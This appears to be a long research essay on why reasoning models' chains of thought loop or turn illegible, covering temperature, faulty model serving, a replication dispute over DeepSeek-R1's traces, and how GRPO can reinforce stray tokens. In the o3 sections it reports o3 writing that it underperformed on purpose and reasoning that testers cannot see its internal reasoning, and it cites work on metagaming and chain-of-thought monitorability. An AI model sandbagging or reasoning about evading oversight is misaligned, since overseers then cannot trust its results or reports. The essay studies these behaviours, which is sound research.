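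In mathematics, the easy move might be to restate a known fact. OpenThinker3-1.5B did this on a problem that pairs up twelve letters to form two-letter words. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeated "the word is the two letters in order" until it ran out of tokens. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped again, while all five of the teacher's made progress. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at T = 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for the key insights. GPT-5 found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

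The second cause involves much smaller errors. In another version of the puzzle, the walker picks a path at random and goes back only from a wrong end point. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, usually in the same direction each time it came back to the junction. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so even a slight bias led the model to repeat the same choice. It took its most frequent path 11.8 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

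Copying earlier choices doesn't fully explain this persistence. The model's top-ranked move was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, but its second-ranked move was also the same on 60% of them, even though greedy decoding never selects that move. When the researchers changed the training walks to slightly favour unvisited paths, the loops under greedy decoding disappeared.

OpenThinker3-1.5B shows a similar pattern when it counts eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it makes the same mistake, reaches a contradiction and starts again. Each round contains real steps, so the trace looks less broken than one that repeats a single sentence.

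Pipis and colleagues also used the first puzzle to study how past repetition reinforces a loop. In one of every thousand training examples, they had the walk go back and forth forever. These examples were too rare to affect the start of a new walk, but once the model had begun to loop, its probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. Without them, that probability stayed about level. So a very small amount of repetitive training text may be enough to make loops hard to leave.

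The evidence for these causes is good for the puzzle models but weaker for real models, as the researchers acknowledge. They had to retrain the puzzle models after a reader found a technical error. The correction changed some results, including how strongly past repetition contributes to the second kind of loop, but not the main conclusions or the measurements on real models.

### What a higher temperature repairs

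Raising the temperature makes the model pick less likely moves more often, so it gets out of most loops before they become entrenched. The model still hasn't learned which move is right, and how much that matters depends on how large the learning error was.

A higher temperature fixed almost all of the problem when the model's probabilities were only slightly off. At T = 1, the model's walks in the second version of the puzzle were about as long as the training walks (29.6 steps against 29.9), and it reached the goal about 99% of the time. Much of the problem remained when the model couldn't identify the right path. In a variant of the first puzzle whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model took an average of 67.4 steps at T = 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal in 72% of cases.

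Real models show the same limit. The OpenThinker3 students rarely looped at higher temperatures, but their traces were still much longer than those of their teacher, QwQ-32B. On the letter-pairing problem, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the number of student continuations with a key insight from 1 to 8 out of 50. The teacher's number hardly changed, going from 34 to 32.

At very high temperatures, accuracy on the puzzle slipped again because the model sometimes sampled a move between two unconnected points, much like a stray token in text. A poorly trained model may therefore have no temperature at which it avoids both loops and invalid moves. Loops can also persist at T = 1, as they did in the long fiction in Roush and colleagues' tests. For these reasons, a loop in a trace is weak evidence that somebody set the temperature too low.

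### "Ok I'm going insane"

o3's best-known loop, the one built from "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", looks different from OpenThinker's. Before it starts, o3 has already written that it underperformed on purpose. In the passage that 1a3orn quotes, it then notes that the testers "can't see internal reasoning" but can work out that it gave wrong answers deliberately. The clauses all begin with "they" and get shorter, until only the verbs change.

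This fits the idea that each repetition makes another more likely, except that the model is repeating a sentence pattern rather than an exact string. The text gradually stops making sense as a run of clauses starting with "they" makes another such clause likely, and recently used verbs are the most likely to recur.

After the remark about going insane, o3 writes that it must state whether it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and that it obviously was. Nostalgebraist has seen the sentence "Ok I'm going insane" word for word in other o3 traces. This suggests that o3 has learned to break out of long runs of repetition by producing that sentence.

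Outcome-based reinforcement learning could produce such an exit without anyone intending it. An attempt that loops until it runs out of tokens gives no answer and gets no reward. An attempt that loops briefly and then escapes can still get full reward, so training would strengthen the escape but do little to discourage the short loop before it. This is a guess about o3, since OpenAI hasn't published the relevant training data, but it would explain why a model might loop often and still finish its work.

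Models can also leave a loop by making a new mistake, without finding what was wrong. On the problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B got past its recurring contradiction by claiming that all eight digits add up to 36 minus the last digit. They add up to 36, as the model had said earlier. The false equation removed the contradiction, and the model then used it to count cases.

### Does the filler help?

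1a3orn suggests that filler may refresh the context, giving the model distance from a failed approach. If so, the "going insane" passage would be useful. 1a3orn compares such filler to going for a walk or playing a video game when stuck, and denies that this makes the model sound too human.

Adele Lopez, commenting on the post, suggested a different benefit. Lopez sometimes silently chants "math math math" before thinking about mathematics, and suspects that certain tokens might likewise put a model in a particular mode. On this view the choice of words matters, whereas if the filler only creates distance, any text of the same length should work as well.

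Two of 1a3orn's predictions don't distinguish context refresh from an ordinary malfunction. The first is that filler should come in large blocks, but any self-reinforcing loop would produce those. The second is that models with tools should need less filler. GPT-5.3-Codex works with tools, yet Apollo still found repetitive loops in its reasoning, with more foreign words than usual in those stretches. This is only weak evidence against the prediction without a rate for a similar model that lacks tools.

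Deleting the filler would be a better test, which 1a3orn proposes in a post but does not carry out. The letter-pairing experiment shows how it could work. Researchers would cut traces just after a block of filler, then sample many continuations from three versions of each: one with the filler intact, one with it deleted, and one with unrelated text of the same length in its place. If context refresh is right, the versions with filler or unrelated text should lead to new approaches more often than the version with the filler deleted. If Lopez is right, the version with filler should do better than the one with unrelated text. If the block is only a malfunction, deleting it should do no harm.

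Context refresh looks doubtful as an explanation for repeated text in particular, given the existing evidence. Repetition pushes old attempts further back, but it also makes more repetition the most likely continuation, so it is a risky way to change the subject. The famous passage isn't a good example of a fresh start either. Before the loop began, o3 had already said that it underperformed on purpose, and it reached the same conclusion afterward. The quoted examples are also a biased sample, because a loop that ends in a joke and a clear answer is much more likely to be quoted than one that runs to the token limit.

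### o3 before and after safety training

If loops helped o3 solve problems, they should have appeared while OpenAI was training it to solve problems. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who has read o3's traces from several stages of training, at first assumed they came from that training. He then saw checkpoints from after much of the capabilities training but before any safety training. Blocks of the "disclaim disclaim illusions" type were far rarer in them than in the released model, so he infers that safety training caused most of them. A comment in the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* likewise calls such blocks "relatively infrequent" before alignment training.

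A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* suspects one training stage in particular, the supervised fine-tuning in deliberative alignment. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, the model learned through deliberative alignment to reason about safety policies when it receives a risky request. In his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo noted that this kind of fine-tuning puts some direct pressure on the reasoning text, though he was describing a separate experiment to reduce scheming, not the training of the released o3.

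It is less clear why fine-tuning would cause loops. Like the OpenThinker3 students, o3 may have learned imperfectly from the traces it was trained to imitate. But those students were small models trained to imitate a much larger one, and o3 is not known to have been trained that way.

The public evidence for Schoen's comparison is thin. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published on OpenAI's alignment blog, studies how o3 came to reason about graders and oversight during capabilities training. It links to four full transcripts from the earlier checkpoint: one from a survey that the model has an incentive to falsify, two from a test where a high score blocks deployment, and one from a question about whether the model is under oversight. The study measures how often the model reasons about oversight, how long its traces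 are, and how often it uses words such as "watchers" and "Redwood", but it doesn't count repeated blocks.

Four transcripts are too few to show a change in the rate of loops. Even if 30% of traces contained a loop, four traces chosen at random would all be free of loops 24% of the time, and these four weren't chosen at random. The comparison therefore depends mostly on Schoen's reading of a larger set. He had good access, and the finding went against what he had expected, which makes it more credible. But other researchers can't check it without more transcripts.

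The cause of the increase in loops is harder to establish than the increase itself. OpenAI's study covers only part of o3's capabilities training, so the released model may differ from the late checkpoint by more than safety training. The subjects o3 reasoned about also changed. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, the share of traces with reasoning about graders or oversight rose from 23.5% at the late checkpoint to 54.5% at release, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test about falsifying logs, the share with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The "going insane" loop grew out of this kind of reasoning, so the change in subject could explain part of the increase in loops. To isolate the effect of safety training, OpenAI could fine-tune the same checkpoint with and without the safety traces and count loops on identical prompts.

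If Schoen is right, sampling alone can't explain o3's loops. Provided that OpenAI sampled both versions of the model with similar settings, the difference must come from what the model had learned. Private shorthand doesn't explain the loops well either, because a compressed dialect should develop while training rewards correct answers to hard problems, and the repeated blocks were rare at that stage. This timing is also evidence against context refresh and against the idea that capabilities training turned accidental repetition into a habit, though safety training could have created a habit of its own.

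The odd words in the later loops were already there before safety training, in traces that still moved from one point to the next. In an excerpt from the earlier checkpoint, which appears in the LessWrong discussion of the metagaming study, o3 is working out how a test could tell a cunning model from an incompetent one. It writes "But overshadow parted illusions:" and continues with a readable sentence about how a typical model would score.

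## Faulty model serving and the dispute over DeepSeek-R1's unreadable traces

Stray tokens and loops can appear even when a server computes the model's probabilities correctly. A serving fault makes those probabilities wrong or corrupts the sampling that follows, so the text no longer reflects what the model learned. OpenAI and Anthropic have each traced garbled output to faults on their own servers. A badly configured host is also the best available explanation for the jumbled tokens in R1's published traces.

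### How a sound model can produce garbled text

A server does billions of multiplications and additions, often spread over several chips, to compute one set of logits. Small errors are normal, and models tolerate many of them.

Some errors come from numerical precision. Most servers run models in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Between 16 and 32 it can only represent multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. This rounding rarely matters by itself, because tokens with nearly equal logits tend to be about equally sensible, but it does matter if two parts of the system round differently and therefore rank different tokens first.

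Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and time. This changes every weight slightly, which in turn changes the logits. The errors in the logits go up about as often as down, but their effects don't cancel out. The softmax function is exponential, so an upward error adds more probability than an equal downward error removes.

In the earlier worked example, the good token stands 22 logits above 100,000 bad ones, which gives about 0.6 stray tokens in a trace of 20,000 at T = 1 without truncation. If quantization adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each bad token's logit, it multiplies the bad tokens' share of the probability by exp(σ²/2) on average. This factor is 1.6 at σ = 1, which gives about one stray token per trace, and 90 at σ = 3, which gives about 50. Mild quantization can therefore be almost harmless,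 while severe quantization can add dozens of stray tokens to a trace.

Faulty kernels can cause much larger errors. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip. Engineers rewrite kernels to make them faster, and a mistake may affect only certain batch sizes or chip arrangements, so the same prompt can work on one request and fail on the next.

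A wrong chat template gives the model the wrong input, even though the arithmetic is still done correctly. Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's message and at the start of their own turn. If a host omits these markers or uses another model's, the model has to continue a kind of text it wasn't trained on. The problem is present from the first token, so it is a less natural explanation for a trace that starts well and becomes unreadable several pages later.

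### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* reproduces one reply that contains the phrase "glad your clicklies to grape-turn-tooth", then mentions the jazz pianist Bill Evans and repeats "Happy listening!" over and over.

According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimization had introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens, and kernels had produced incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. Engineers identified the problem within minutes of opening the investigation, and ChatGPT was working normally again about seven and a half hours later. ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* reported at the time that some Reddit users suspected the temperature setting. This was a reasonable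 guess, since output becomes almost completely unstable above 1.5, as one user pointed out.

OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until later that year, so this kind of gibberish can occur without reinforcement learning for reasoning. The reply about Bill Evans also mixes invented words with a loop, so a single fault can produce text that looks like two different problems. A reader can't tell a faulty kernel from a high temperature from the words alone.

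### Stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models between August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The other two corrupted the choice of tokens.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic usually applies top-p truncation at 0.99 or 0.999 to keep out nonsense, but this doesn't protect against such errors, because top-p keeps any token with a high probability,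 even when that probability is a mistake.

A compiler bug had the opposite effect and could remove the most probable token. Anthropic computes next-token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit numbers to save time. Different steps then gave different tokens the highest probability, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

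Lowering the temperature wouldn't help in such a case, since even greedy decoding would take the best of the remaining tokens. The runner-up is often a reasonable word in ordinary prose, but it is always nonsense in the worked example, where only one token is good.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the degradation that users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Benchmark scores therefore may not reveal a serving fault. The two token-selection bugs affected Claude on Anthropic's own service but not on other companies' platforms, so a developer's own deployment isn't always more reliable than a third party's.

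Stray foreign characters have at least two documented explanations. Zyphra attributed those in its model's traces to sampling, while those in Claude's answers appeared because a server miscalculated the token probabilities. The log-probability test described earlier would distinguish these cases, but only for someone with a correctly working copy of the model.

### Jose's measurements

Before Jose wrote *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, researchers had done very little systematic work on how readable traces are. He tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero (a sibling of R1), QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Claude. The other four, which he classed as non-reasoning models, were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled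 from R1.

OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the traces for legibility, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. To get finer measurements, Jose cut each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters, usually five to ten per trace, and had each chunk graded separately. The plain opening of R1's bromobenzene trace got a 1. A condensed but readable passage got a 3, and the sentence with Sibelius in it got a 5. A passage containing "SO sulfuric Isaac get earlierDeut" got a 7. Jose thinks text scoring above 5 starts to become difficult to monitor.

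R1's traces had a mean score of 4.30, with a standard deviation of 2.13, and 29.4% of them scored above 7. Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text. Traces usually started out very legible and became much less so later on. Jose also found that models wrote less legible traces on harder questions.

Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause, mainly because V3, the model from which DeepSeek trained both R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text. This comparison is valid only if V3 and R1 ran on equally sound servers. The contrast with Claude has a similar weakness, because Anthropic controls where Claude runs, whereas Jose reached R1 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to one of many hosts.

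A serving fault could also explain some of the pattern within traces. The model is less certain on a hard question, so a smaller error is enough to put a bad token among the likely ones. It is harder to explain why the traces start out legible, because a fault that affected every token equally should garble the start too. The fault would have to have grown worse as the trace got longer, or stray tokens would have to have made further stray tokens more likely.

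### The same code on another host

Nostalgebraist had used R1 heavily through OpenRouter and didn't recognise Jose's description. The R1 traces Nostalgebraist had seen on GPQA questions were typically long but fluent to the end, and only badly configured hosts returned garbled text. Nostalgebraist offered to bet that the problem varied between hosts. Jose replied that he had seen clean traces from some hosts, but that OpenRouter's labels marked those hosts as running quantized versions. If the labels were right, the clean traces came from less faithful copies of the model than the strange ones did.

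Nostalgebraist tested this in April 2026 by rerunning Jose's code, as *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes. The original run matching the paper's R1 results used three samples for each of the first 100 GPQA Diamond questions. Its configuration listed two hosts, but the logs showed that every request went to one of them, Targon. By 2026 neither offered R1 on OpenRouter, which left only Novita and Azure. Nostalgebraist first tried both, but Azure often returned empty answers, apparently because the model ran out of room while still reasoning, so nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Novita alone.

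| Host | Mean illegibility | Standard deviation | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.305 | 2.135 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (nostalgebraist) | 2.280 | 0.755 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

The Novita traces had none of the earlier garbled text, and none scored above 5. Only three scored 5, and the problems GPT-4o flagged in them were mild: complex chemical notation, a convoluted naming process and repetitive explanations.

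Chance can't explain the fall in illegibility, which is about nine standard errors even if the three samples per question are counted as one. The rise in correct answers is only about one standard error, so it could be chance, but the fall in incorrect answers is about three. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from answers moving from incorrect to partially correct.

The difference was larger on the questions that had produced the worst traces. Among questions with an average illegibility of at least 7 in Jose's data, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the host, because nostalgebraist selected the questions for Targon's poor results on them. Some of those traces were bad by luck, so a second Targon run would probably have gone somewhat better too. The overall difference in errors, 40.3% against 28.8%,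 doesn't have this problem.

These results undermine Jose's suggestion about quantization. The Targon deployment was labeled "fp8", an 8-bit format, and as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Novita also used fp8. DeepSeek released R1's weights in fp8, so the label isn't a sign of damage. Nostalgebraist's main argument is that a serving fault is very unlikely to make a model better at chemistry, so the host with the more accurate R1 is probably running it more faithfully.

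Novita's copy of R1 wrote plain English and made fewer mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the view of one commenter on the replication that token soup is linguistic drift with a structure people could learn. If R1 had learned such a dialect, it should have used it on any host that ran the weights properly.

### What the replication leaves open

Nobody has identified what was wrong with Targon's deployment. It may have been a faulty kernel or just a sampling setting, and in either case the strange text would be a sampling artifact. Jose's recollection that a low temperature helped would fit the second explanation. If the code left the temperature to the host, Targon's default may have been higher than Novita's.

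The ideal comparison would have been with DeepSeek's own service, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1 there. Running the published weights on a carefully checked server would do instead. The two runs were also six months apart, so the hosts' software may have changed.

Nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce all of the paper's statistics either. The mean, standard deviation and box plot matched, but the percentages of traces above various scores didn't match any of the runs in Jose's repository. Nostalgebraist counted 60 original traces (about 20%) that scored 7 or more, whereas the paper puts 29.4% above 7. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, since the figure for Novita was zero. Another version of the experiment, which used all the GPQA Diamond questions with one sample each, gave broadly similar results on Novita.

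Jose found the replication "pretty convincing". In his reply, he accepted that bad inference setups had contaminated his results and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have benchmarked each host's R1 instead of trusting OpenRouter's labels. He thought a blog post about a subset of the results would have been more appropriate than a paper.

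He still found his tests of whether models use illegible text interesting, and he thought the Qwen results were less sensitive to the choice of host, though he wasn't confident. He also said that Schoen's claims about OpenAI's models held up without his paper. Those claims rest on o3 transcripts that OpenAI released itself, and random errors in a server's arithmetic would not repeatedly produce "disclaim" and "watchers".

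Jose also disputed one inference from the accuracy figures, arguing that illegible reasoning might help a model even if legible reasoning would have helped it more. Nostalgebraist agreed and said the claim had only ever been that illegible reasoning was worse than legible reasoning. Nostalgebraist suspects that Targon's gibberish was no more useful than stopping the trace early, but didn't test this.

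### What a legibility score measures

Four days after nostalgebraist's results circulated, lbernick's *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reported a second attempt to reproduce Jose's findings. This attempt also used Jose's code and Novita's 8-bit R1, and again no trace scored above 5. Because both replications used the same host, they are good evidence that Novita's R1 produces readable traces but provide little evidence about other hosts.

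Lbernick did rule out another explanation for the change, which was that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o between the two experiments and made it a more lenient grader. When lbernick had GPT-4o regrade Jose's original R1 traces, the new scores largely matched the old ones.

The least legible trace in lbernick's run scored a 5, but it is tedious rather than unreadable, and every sentence makes sense on its own. R1 has to work out the product of a four-step chemical synthesis. It finds a structure early on, then spends several pages going back and forth over whether it also needs to specify how the atoms are arranged in space. It tries to draw the molecule in text, stops and starts again. At one point it writes "I'm getting confused." GPT-4o gave the same score to Jose's excerpt with a composer's name in the middle of a chemical term.

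Lbernick had several other models grade QwQ's traces with Jose's prompt, and their scores differed significantly from one another. So although GPT-4o gives consistent scores when it grades the same text twice, another model given the same prompt may score it quite differently. This doesn't affect the comparison between Targon and Novita, because GPT-4o graded both, but a mean of 4.30 can be interpreted only in relation to the grader that produced it.

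To find out what raises GPT-4o's scores, lbernick searched QwQ's traces and the grader's written explanations for particular characters and phrases. Two things went with high scores:

- Chinese text. Traces with 100 or more Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high score. Yet when GPT-4o-mini translated a random sample of the non-English passages, it judged almost all of them coherent in context.
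- Hesitation. Traces with many phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait, maybe I messed up" tended to score higher, although a reader can follow them without difficulty.

lbernick found no such link for repetition, whether measured by repeated phrases or by how far the text could be compressed. So GPT-4o's score partly reflects language switching and indecision, and may not detect loops. However, some of the correlation may come from difficulty, since hard questions probably lead to more Chinese, more hesitation and more real nonsense.

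Jose had heard a similar criticism, that the grader inflated scores for reasoning that is legible but hard to follow. He thought this was a smaller problem than the faulty host. That seems right for R1, since its highest-scoring passages really are gibberish. The grading problem matters more for QwQ, because fewer than ten of its traces scored 8 or 9 and GPT-4o mixes up different kinds of difficulty in the middle of the scale.

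Other researchers define legibility differently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a human can read and follow the reasoning and, separately, whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. It applies both measures only to difficult tasks that the model solves. That rule would have excluded most of R1's worst traces, since 42 of the 60 that scored 7 or more led to incorrect answers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, criticise earlier work for defining legibility inconsistently and cite Jose's AI grader as one of several approaches. They are interested in cases where one model reads another's trace, for example to monitor or learn from it. A model might have no trouble reading QwQ's Chinese.

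None of these definitions separates the kinds of strange text that the competing explanations address. A more useful grader would count unrelated words, meaningful foreign words, loops and clipped sentences separately. Lbernick recommends using AI graders only to pick out traces for people to read.

### QwQ and R1-Zero

QwQ is the stronger of the two remaining cases. When lbernick reran Jose's code on it, the traces scored as badly as before, possibly worse. The bad scores were therefore not caused by a temporary problem that had gone away by 2026.

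The scores could still mislead in two ways. They may largely reflect Chinese text and hesitation, which QwQ produces a lot of. They could also reflect the host, because nobody has reported for QwQ the comparison between hosts that settled the matter for R1. Jose believes the Qwen results depend less on the host, but this is an impression, and nostalgebraist didn't know QwQ well enough to say. Checking a host by its benchmark score would take some care, since Sun and colleagues found that small differences in evaluation conditions shift QwQ-32B's results.

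A proper test could run on a single large GPU, since QwQ's 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes in 16-bit form. A researcher could run the model with Qwen's recommended settings, confirm that it matches Qwen's published benchmark scores and then ask people who read Chinese to check the traces. If unrelated words still appeared, faulty hosting or grading could not explain them. The researcher could then use the log-probabilities to tell whether QwQ had learned to write them.

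R1-Zero is harder to check. DeepSeek trained it without the steps it later added to make R1 more readable, so it is the DeepSeek model most likely to produce strange text even when served correctly. But lbernick found that no company still offers it through an API. Even at 8 bits per weight, its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes on a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Neither replication included it. Jose's scores for R1-Zero came through OpenRouter, like his scores for R1, and nobody has checked whether the host was running it correctly.

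## How reinforcement learning can turn accidental tokens into a habit

Stray tokens also appear in the attempts that a model learns from. Reinforcement learning can turn these sampling artifacts into spandrels, which are habits that form as by-products of training and not because they are useful. Whether the habit forms depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit to individual tokens.

### How GRPO assigns credit

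DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and many other developers use versions of it. The method compares the rewards within a group of attempts at the same problem. If Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the attempt's advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ.

GRPO gives this number to every token in the attempt. If it is positive, training makes each of those tokens more likely in its context, and if it is negative, less likely.

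Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets four right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If a meaningless burst of tokens appears in three of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones, its advantages add up to +2, so training pushes the model to produce the burst more often even though it didn't help.

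Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, call this "positive-credit contamination" and show a case from the training of a small Qwen model. Before solving a geometry problem, the model writes a pointless table, some corrupted mathematical terms, a few words of Korean, the name "Daisy" and "You're absolutely right". It then restates the problem and gets the correct answer, 100. The attempt's advantage was 2.6458, the square root of 7, which is the advantage of the only correct attempt in a group of eight with rewards of 1 and 0. "Daisy" therefore got over two and a half times as much credit as a token in the example above.

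### Why the pushes cancel on average

1a3orn's explanation of spandrels relies on the credit that tokens get in successful attempts. But training also penalizes tokens in failed attempts, and a burst that has nothing to do with success will appear in those too.

If the burst appears in four of the eight attempts at random, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Bursts in correct attempts | Bursts in wrong attempts | Net push | Probability |
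|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +4 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1 | +2 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 4 | −4 | 1.4% |

The lucky split in the worked example is as likely as the opposite split, so the average push is zero. The average is also zero on harder problems. When one attempt in eight is correct, it has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each, so a burst that appears in one attempt usually gets a small push down and occasionally a large push up.

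A useless token keeps spreading only through a run of luck, a correlation with success, or a bias in the training algorithm. GRPO gives the same credit to every token in an attempt, but that alone doesn't make useless tokens spread.

### Luck and correlation

Random pushes don't cancel exactly. In the example with four bursts, the net push has a standard deviation of about 1.5 per group, so after 10,000 groups the total would typically be about 150 above or below zero. A correlation with success that added only 0.05 per group would contribute 500 over the same period. Luck therefore matters most early on, or for tokens whose correlation with success is very close to zero.

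Luck especially affects rare tokens because each one causes a large update when it is sampled. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 99.9% gets a thousandth of the attempt's advantage, while a rare token gets nearly all of it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, identify these large updates as a problem for GRPO in general. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, go further by masking the updates from rare tokens they consider spurious.

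A habit acquired by chance can also persist. When all the attempts in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, so once a model reliably solves a certain kind of problem, training on more problems of that kind neither reinforces nor removes its odd words.

In 1a3orn's example, a model reasons well, then stumbles and repeats a word. Because the stumble follows good reasoning, it correlates with success and receives a lot of credit. But other attempts reach the same point and continue normally. If they succeed equally often, the normal text receives just as much credit, and the stumble does not become more likely relative to it. The next token at that point is drawn at random, so the attempts that stumble can do better on average only if the stumble helps.

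This leaves two ways for a correlation to become a habit. The strange text may really help, for instance by refreshing the context, in which case it isn't a spandrel. Or an update that strengthens good reasoning may also strengthen whatever the model tends to write alongside it, because all of the model's behaviour depends on the same weights. The second is closer to what 1a3orn describes, but the arithmetic of credit assignment doesn't show how strong this effect is.

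### Biases in the algorithm

A training algorithm can also systematically favour useless tokens. The original version of GRPO does this through length normalisation, which averages the loss over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a long attempt counts for less. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.0002 when the attempt stops after 5,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 when it rambles on to 10,000. Training therefore discourages stopping twice as strongly as rambling, so rambling becomes more likely relative to stopping.

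*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that overlong attempts often contain gibberish and repeated words, and that GRPO's averaging fails to penalise these effectively. This caused an unhealthy rise in response length and randomness. DAPO instead gives every token equal weight, whatever the length of its attempt.

A KL penalty discourages strange habits. KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. If the reference model would write a token once in 10 million draws and the trained model now writes it once in 100, that token adds about 0.115 to the divergence at that position. Training multiplies this by a small coefficient, such as 0.001, so the penalty is tiny compared with an advantage of 1. But the penalty always pushes toward the reference model, so its effect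 accumulates while random pushes mostly cancel.

The commenter emanuelr argues against random drift on the grounds that training keeps a model close to its original probabilities. That argument depends largely on this penalty, which some developers leave out. Lou and colleagues trained without one, and so did Meta for its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming.

Both kept another safeguard, clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability much further once it has changed by a set proportion. Clipping limits the change in each update but not the total change over many updates. Lou and colleagues allowed a rise of 28% and a fall of 20%. A token that rose by 28% in every update would be 100,000 times more likely after 47 updates. The uneven limits could also slightly favour rare tokens. A token that rises by 28% and then falls by 20% ends up 2.4% more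 likely, whereas with limits of 20% both ways it would end up 4% less likely. Real updates often don't reach these limits, so this bias may be small.

The remaining bias comes from a mismatch between two programs. Developers usually generate attempts with fast serving software and compute the updates with separate training software, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Suppose that at some point in a trace, the sampler draws a stray token 2% of the time, but the trainer gives it a probability of 1%. The average push on the token is then 0.01 times the average advantage of attempts that reach that point. After good reasoning, that average is positive, so training makes the stray token more likely even though it doesn't help. A mismatch can therefore produce the habit in 1a3orn's example even if the stumble has no benefit. Attempts sampled at a temperature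 of 1.5 would have the same problem if the trainer computed its probabilities at 1.

The standard remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. In the example, this halves the stray token's updates and removes the bias. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that the basic algorithm with this correction was the most stable when the model trained only on fresh attempts. When each batch was used for several updates, so that later updates relied on slightly outdated attempts, stable training also needed clipping and a technique for keeping the model's internal routing consistent between the two programs. These results concern training stability rather than strange words, but they show that the mismatch is large enough to cause problems in training.

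### Stray tokens in successful attempts

Lou and colleagues checked how often real training rewards bad text. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in successful attempts by Qwen3-1.7B-Base during the first 50 updates. At each checkpoint they analysed, between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens were part of a marked error. These errors could be gibberish, but they could also be wrong calculations that the model later corrected. The count shows that misplaced credit is common, but not that it makes strange text more frequent.

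The proposed remedy, TACO, reduces the credit for tokens that were surprising in context. A token counts as risky if its log-probability is more than about 4.6 below the model's average for that step, a factor of about 100 in probability. TACO uses this average because an unlikely token is normal when the model is uncertain but suspicious when one continuation is much more likely than the rest. The riskiest tokens keep a tenth of their positive credit and all of their negative credit. In the worked example, the burst would get 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 instead of +2.

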